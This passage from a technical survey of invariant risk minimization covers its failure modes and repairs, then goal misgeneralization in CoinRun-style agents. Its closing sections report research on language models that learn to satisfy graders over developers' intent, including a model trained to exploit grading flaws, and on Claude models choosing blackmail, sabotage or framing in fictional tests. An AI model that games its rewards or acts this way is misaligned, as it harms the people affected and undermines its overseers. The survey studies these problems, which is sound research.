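| Both | 1.0% | 93.2% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the one with the lowest training error, which is not the correct predictor. A third training environment with means (1, 0) would solve the problem, because no combination of the two environmental features has the same best classifier in all three environments. The middle row illustrates a separate theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the correct predictor.

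With five invariant and five environmental features, this result requires six environments, one fewer than Theorem 9. The difference is much larger for images, because the number of environments Theorem 9 requires grows with the dimension of the input even when only a few underlying features matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that Theorem 9 does not establish the rank of the representation that IRM learns.

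Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious cue, so it satisfies the condition, at least by analogy. DomainBed's real-image datasets provide three or five training environments, and photographs probably differ in many more ways than that, which is consistent with IRM's failure to beat ERM on them. Having too few environments cannot be the whole explanation, since nobody has counted the spurious features in a photograph and several of those datasets contain little correlation shift.

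### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's constraint in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 environmental features with variance 1. Nearly all samples from an environment then lie at a distance of about 10 from their mean. The construction has three steps:

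1. Draw a ball of radius 14 around the mean of each label in each training environment.
2. Let the representation output only the invariant features inside the balls, and all the features outside them.
3. Put the classifier that ERM would have learned on top.

Inside the balls, the classifier receives no environmental features, so it makes the same predictions as the correct predictor. For balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$, where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features, the share of training data outside them is at most

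$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min\left(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\right)}{8}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon = 2$, so the share of samples outside is at most $e^{-12.5}$, or about four in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this share. On these samples, the predictor uses ERM's rule, which has a lower training error than the correct rule and so helps offset the penalty.

In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, almost every sample falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, because ERM already does well in environments close to the training ones.

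The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. To reach it, a network would have to learn to switch features at the edge of its training data. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. It would not work on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for nonlinear IRM, but gives little indication of how often trained networks fail this way.

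### How IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault that remains with unlimited data and any number of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$. The second, $X_2$, stands for colour and disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$. In the original task, the training environments $(\alpha, \beta)$ are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and IRM with a linear classifier finds the correct rule.

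It fails when the environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is the more reliable cue. The table gives each rule's output when shape is +1 and its loss, which is half the mean squared error. Reversing the signs of the inputs reverses the sign of the output. The test environment is (0.1, 0.9).

| Rule | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss |
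|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear version relies on colour even more than ERM does. To see why, call the two outputs $a$ and $b$. The condition for a zero IRMv1 penalty then becomes

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

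Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so an equation that holds for two values of $\beta$ holds for all of them. The equation holds if $a = b$, which gives the correct rule (0.8) and the zero rule, or if $a + b = 1.25$, which gives 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. Extra environments cannot remove these unwanted solutions. If $\beta$ is below 0.28 in every training environment, the rule in the table has the lowest training loss of the four, however many environments there are. Kamath and colleagues credit Bottou, one of IRM's authors, with part of this analysis.

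The unwanted rule passes IRMv1's test because its errors cancel. In the first environment, when shape and colour are both +1, the average label is 0.946 and the rule outputs 0.956. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.385 and the rule outputs 0.294. The rule is too high on one kind of input and too low on the other, so no single multiplier improves it. Exact IRM excludes the rule because it allows a classifier that adjusts each output separately, and the best adjustments differ between environments. For example, the average of 0.946 becomes 0.929 in the second environment. IRMv1 therefore fails because of the linear classifier that makes it practical. Raising the penalty weight makes the result worse because it moves the solution from the ERM rule towards the unwanted one.

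All three trained rules in this example assign the same class to every input, so the damage is to their confidence, not their accuracy. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with these flip rates. ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss, and for both methods the network with the best training objective did about as badly as always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

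Exact IRM can also fail. In another example from the same paper, two features each give an invariant predictor. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 across environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst environment.

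With finite samples, random variation makes it very unlikely that any useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM succeeds and changed the flip rates by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise. IRM with a linear classifier then produced the zero rule. With a fixed penalty weight, IRM can tolerate some noise, but the weight must grow at a suitable rate as the data increase to approach the ideal solution. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that small changes to the best regression rule can make IRMv1 unstable and leave it worse than ERM in new environments.

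### Proposed repairs

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing IRM's constraint with the simpler aim of making the training risks equal. Its method, REx, has two versions. One penalises the variance of the risks across environments. The other minimises the worst risk after extending the differences between environments beyond the range seen in training. On Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour alone has error rates of 10% and 20% in the training environments. Extending that trend far enough gives the rule's 90% error rate in the test environment, while a rule based on shape stays at 25%.

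REx with a strong variance penalty solves the two-bit problem, where IRMv1 fails, because the correct rule has the lowest loss among rules whose two training losses are equal. The result is reversed in Example 1, where the correct rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, has unequal errors (10 and 20). The rule $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which uses only the effect, has an error of 1 in both environments, and no other linear rule has equal errors. A strong REx penalty would therefore select $X_2$, the feature that IRM was designed to discard. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data, so IRM has the advantage when some environments are noisier than others.

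REx does better than IRM under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between each input and its label does not. Every predictor is then already invariant, so IRM's constraint rules none of them out. Krueger and colleagues report that REx clearly outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST with added covariate shift and on simulated robotics tasks. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to REx and similar objectives, so REx also needs many environments.

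Kartik Ahuja and colleagues studied cases where the invariant features completely determine the label. If an animal's shape determines what it is, a representation that keeps both shape and background also satisfies IRM's constraint, because the background adds no information once the shape is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information the representation may carry, which favours shape alone. They prove that this fixes important failures of this kind and keeps IRM's successes in other cases. They also prove that linear classification needs much stronger limits on the shift than linear regression does, and that no method can succeed without these limits.

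Another paper by Ahuja's group, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compares how much data ERM and IRM need. Under covariate shift, they approach the same solution at similar rates. ERM stays biased even with unlimited data when a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, or when some inputs are effects of the label. In those cases, IRM comes close to the desired solution with finite data if polynomial equations generate the data. Most DomainBed datasets are closer to covariate shift than to those cases, which may explain part of the DomainBed results.

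### Six small tests

Lopez-Paz's group answered the theoretical criticism partly with tests on which IRM does poorly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents three linear problems, each with a second version that scrambles the inputs. Example 1 is a larger form of the cause-and-effect regression. Example 2 imitates the cows-and-camels problem, with animal features 100 times smaller than background features. In Example 3, the invariant features separate the classes by a small margin, while the spurious features separate them by a large one but differently in each environment.

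By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments with 10,000 samples each. At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features among the examples, so a model that uses them does worse. They chose settings on held-out training data and repeated everything 50 times. The table gives errors averaged over the three environments. AND-mask changes a model's weights only where most environments agree on the direction of the change. The oracle is ERM trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled.

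| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, mean squared error | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| Example 2, misclassified | 42% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Example 3, misclassified | 48% | 49% | 34% | 0% |

IRMv1 comes close to the oracle only on Example 1, the kind of problem that motivated it. Example 2 is hard because a model can use the spurious features to bring its training error almost to zero, and a penalty computed from that error then has little effect. Adding environments did not help IRMv1 overtake ERM on this example. On Example 3, however, IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the best possible result once there were about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the same threshold for a similar model, and here it appears with finite data and ordinary gradient-based training.

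### How many environments and samples are enough

The threshold applies to predictors that must work in any environment, however extreme. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study an easier goal, where training and test environments are drawn at random from the same population and the model must keep its error below a level $\tau$ in nearly all new environments. They assume only that some rule in the available class has an error of at most $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment, for some margin $\alpha$.

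The number of environments needed then depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of dividing it in two, some rule has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on one part and above $\tau$ on the other. It is at most of order $D\log(1/\alpha)$, where $D$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class of rules can produce. It can be much smaller, and it is 1 if the environments are similar enough. A version of ERM that minimises the largest training error across environments achieves the bound, up to logarithmic factors, without any invariance penalty. This result is more encouraging than the one for IRM if hospitals can be sampled at random from the population of interest, but it doesn't apply to a new hospital from outside that population.

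Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption of random sampling and let an adversary choose all the environments. No method can then guarantee a low error, so they require the model to do about as well as the worst rule that is still consistent with the training environments. With $k$ training environments, the total number of labelled examples needed is roughly proportional to $kD$. If the comparison also includes rules that fail on a small share $\gamma$ of the environments, this number falls to roughly $D/\gamma$, which does not depend on $k$. For 1,000 environments, $D = 100$ and $\gamma = 1\%$, the leading term falls from 100,000 to 10,000.

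The reduction comes with a weaker guarantee, because the comparison now includes more rules, some of which may be worse than any included before. Even the stronger guarantee means little if the training environments are uninformative. Dwork and colleagues also prove that labelled data from the new environment does not reduce the worst-case amount of training data needed unless there is enough of it to learn from on its own.

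More data cannot make up for missing assumptions about the environments. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, note that observations from finitely many environments do not uniquely determine how sensitive each feature is to the environment. They also show that, in a simplified model, a penalty's mathematical form determines whether it removes a spurious feature completely at a finite strength or only shrinks it. Matching both the means and the covariances of features removes the spurious feature, while matching covariances alone only shrinks it.

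A model that learns a spurious cue does not necessarily fail. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses ERM on two binary cues much like those of Kamath and colleagues. ERM switches to the spurious cue when that cue's average correlation with the label in training exceeds the invariant cue's. On Colored MNIST these correlations are 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape, so ERM should use colour, and it does. A colour rule fails when the correlation reverses, but in an environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, its error is 20%, against 25% for a shape rule.

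## What the work implies for robustness and for systems that learn the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue mislabels pictures, but a system that chooses actions can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

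### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

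An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so raw scores can mislead. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomisation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

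To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, the CoinRun researchers compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it is a "device" $d$ following a fixed rule with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths through a small grid. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar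 start, the figures were 72 and 69, so these paths were more probable under the device explanation. The researchers generated the paths themselves and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

It is also hard to tell exactly which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Yet when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

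### How this resembles a spurious correlation

The right-hand end of a CoinRun level plays the same role as the green pasture behind a cow. Both predict success throughout training, and nothing in the training data shows that they are the wrong thing to learn. What the model learns then depends on which feature is easier to learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward is consistent with either choice. Brown and Young studied such tendencies in over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and they also identify salient features as a main factor.

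The analogy is weaker for consequences. A classifier that has learned the background mislabels individual pictures, but an agent with a wrong goal can use everything else it has learned to pursue that goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that this may lead the agent into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents. Competence also makes the fault harder to notice, because an observer who sees the agent clear every obstacle may reasonably conclude that training worked.

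David Krueger has contributed to both literatures. He was the lead author of the 2020 paper on risk extrapolation, the alternative to IRM that equalises training risks, and he joined the CoinRun project after its first preprint. The CoinRun paper, citing both IRM and risk extrapolation, says that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments "might help" an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but it does not test this. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, discusses goal misgeneralization as a danger of distribution shift and lists IRM and risk extrapolation among the training methods that address such shifts. Its inclusion of IRM is not evidence that the method has corrected an agent's goal.

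### When the substitute never fails in training

The definition of an invariant predictor shows where this hope runs out. Suppose that colour matches the label in every picture from every training environment. Code both as +1 or −1, and let the representation output the colour, so that $\Phi(X) = Y$. With the squared error halved, the risk in any training environment is

$$R^e(w \cdot \Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(wY - Y)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

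The best multiplier is 1 in every environment, so colour gives an invariant predictor, with zero error and zero IRMv1 penalty whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$. If the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, the best rule based on shape has a risk of 0.375, so IRM will learn colour instead. If shape also predicts the label perfectly, the objective has the same value for both rules. The same tie occurs in CoinRun, where the end of the level marks the coin's position in all 100,000 training levels, and dividing those levels into environments would not change that.

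The method therefore needs environments that differ in how often the intended goal and its substitute disagree. If colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in every environment, it is still invariant. If it agrees 100% of the time in one and 98% in another, the best multipliers are 1 and 0.96, and exact IRM rejects it. But IRMv1 barely penalizes the difference. Over the two environments, a rule that outputs 0.98 times the colour has a total penalty of about 0.0008 and a total error of 0.04, compared with an error of 0.75 for the shape rule. The penalty weight has to exceed about 925 before the shape rule has the lower objective.

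This also helps explain why randomising 2% of levels worked so well without an invariance penalty. The coin predicts reward perfectly, so an agent that runs to the right loses some reward in those levels and gains nothing elsewhere. Colored MNIST is harder because the intended cue is noisier than colour, so ERM relies on colour even though colour fails in far more than 2% of the training pictures. An invariance method can help when the intended cue predicts less well in training than its substitute, but a few counterexamples may be enough when the intended goal predicts reward perfectly.

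### Doing without given environments

Someone has to label the environments, which is expensive. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023), by Mohammad Pezeshki, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, looks for a way around this by training two copies of a network, each on a random half of the data. When one copy makes a confident mistake on an example from the other copy's half, the wrong answer tends to replace that example's label in the other copy's training. This makes both copies rely more on whatever easy pattern they share. After training, the examples misclassified by the copy that did not train on them form one environment, and the rest form another.

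Pooled Colored MNIST shows why this could work. Two networks that follow colour would be wrong on the 15% of pictures where colour and label disagree. Separating those pictures from the rest gives one environment in which colour always agrees with the label and one in which it never does, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Pezeshki and colleagues report that, on the group of examples each model handles worst, existing methods were as accurate with XRM's environments as with human-made annotations. Earlier methods for discovering environments needed some human annotations to choose their settings.

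XRM relies on the easy pattern being the unwanted one. If the networks had followed shape, their mistakes would have split the data by shape, and an invariance method would have kept colour and discarded shape. XRM also cannot help when a cue is perfectly correlated with the label, because networks that follow that cue make no mistakes from which to build a second environment.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2025), by Reza Bayat, Pezeshki, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, uses held-out predictions for a different purpose. A large network can fit most of its data with a spurious cue and memorise the exceptions. Its training error then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn the intended pattern. Bayat and colleagues' method, memorization-aware training, shifts the network's outputs during training according to a model's predictions on examples it has not seen. This makes the spurious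 cue and memorisation less useful for reducing the training loss, so training favours a pattern that also covers the exceptions. They report better accuracy under distribution shift, though this method too depends on the data containing exceptions.

*Context Is Environment* (2023), by Sharut Gupta, Lopez-Paz and colleagues including Kartik Ahuja, proposes in-context risk minimization instead of searching for a single rule that ignores the environment. The model sees a series of unlabelled examples from one environment and predicts each label using the examples before it. In handwriting recognition, for example, where each writer is an environment, accuracy rose once the model had seen other characters by the same person. The training data still have to be grouped by environment, but nobody has to describe the new one. Because the model sees inputs from the new environment, which ordinary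 domain generalization rules out, its scores are not directly comparable with DomainBed's.

Unlabelled examples can show that something has changed, but they may not show which goal was intended. A coin in the middle of a level is consistent with both "get the coin" and "reach the end". *CoinRun* is somewhat encouraging because its concept-extrapolation agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and it turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Such an agent must have some built-in reason to treat the two goals as separate possibilities, because the data alone do not determine which one matters.

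### Invariance methods in language models

With language models, researchers can often write the environments they need. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) does this for distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's worked answers. A small model may learn to solve a problem about dollars but fail when the same arithmetic appears in a question about drug doses. Cheng and colleagues started with 50,000 problems and had a larger model extract each problem's logical structure and rewrite it as questions in mathematics, medicine, law and science.

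For each group of four questions, the method calculates how training on each one would change the small model's weights. Let $V_d$ be the variance of the proposed changes in direction $d$ across the four subjects. The method multiplies the average change in that direction by

$$M_d = \exp(-\tau V_d),$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. Where the subjects agree, $V_d$ is near zero and the change goes through almost in full. A variance of 2 cuts it to 37%, and a variance of 6 to 5%. This is a gradual version of AND-mask.

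On one reasoning benchmark, the method reached 79.4% on unfamiliar kinds of problem, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best rival. The 14.3-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is the largest across four benchmarks, though training took twice as long per pass through the data. The result supports using matched environments but not IRM's own penalty, since Cheng and colleagues consider constraints of its type hard to scale to language models. The designers also knew what should stay the same, so they could hold the logic fixed and vary the subject, which is much harder for a goal that nobody can write down precisely.

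Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to IRM in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, where they try to correct a fact in a model that handles both images and text. If an editor teaches the model about reflections using a tabby cat in front of a mirror, the correction should extend to a dog in front of a mirror but not affect how the model counts cats when there is no mirror. They treat this as an IRM problem and add a penalty on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall, to make the edit less sensitive to irrelevant changes of context. They report that their experiments support the method. Correcting one known fact is a much narrower task than correcting a goal, though, because the editor can list examples of what should and should not change.

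### Reward as the thing that stays the same

Developers now train language models extensively by reinforcement learning, with a program or another model grading the answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin with the CoinRun agent and argue that satisfying the grader can become the same kind of substitute goal. A model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even where its developers want something else.

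To measure this, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader likes some feature $f$, such as a particular coding style, and another authority, such as the user or the developer, dislikes it. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f).$$

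A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. That model's mean gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

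The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seeking.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that the reward does not target. Their account recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if $z$ records whether an answer has the trait and $w$ is the factor by which an update raises or lowers that answer's weight, the trait's average frequency changes by

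$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

If 20% of answers have the trait and an update multiplies their weight by 1.2, leaving the others alone, the trait's share rises to 0.24/1.04, or 23%. After ten such updates it is 61%. This can happen even if the trait doesn't cause the reward and only occurs together with it, as the green pasture does with cows. In tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

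More varied training may favour reward-seeking, which is awkward for the invariance idea. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is diverse enough, even if it starts out very rare.

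The numbers above roughly illustrate why. If the ten updates are spread over ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets one update and reaches 23%, while a strategy that works in all of them, and carries over from each to the next, gets ten updates and reaches 61%.

Seeking reward would also pass IRM's test. A rule of doing whatever the grader rewards works equally well in every training environment, so requiring the same best rule everywhere does not exclude it. This is an inference from the definition of an invariant predictor, not a result that Højmark or van der Weij and their colleagues report. The problem is also worse than in CoinRun, where a designer can move the coin and use the reward to tell which goal was right. If a designer builds an environment in which the grader and the developer's intention disagree, the reward still matches the grader's judgment. Separating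 the two goals requires a better grader or information from outside the grader.

Some training does generalize well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude models could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

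In a dataset that looked quite different, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's statement of its intended character, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches reasons as well as actions, but they say they do not fully understand why several of their methods succeed.

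Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training produced a small but significant improvement on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. In IRM's terms, one could say that these additions varied the setting while the right response stayed the same, although they don't use IRM or separate the data into environments for a penalty.

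This is consistent with van der Weij and colleagues' prediction. Training in varied environments favours whatever succeeds across them, and Kutasov and colleagues had checked the answers that succeeded in their safety data against the intended character. But they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage it.
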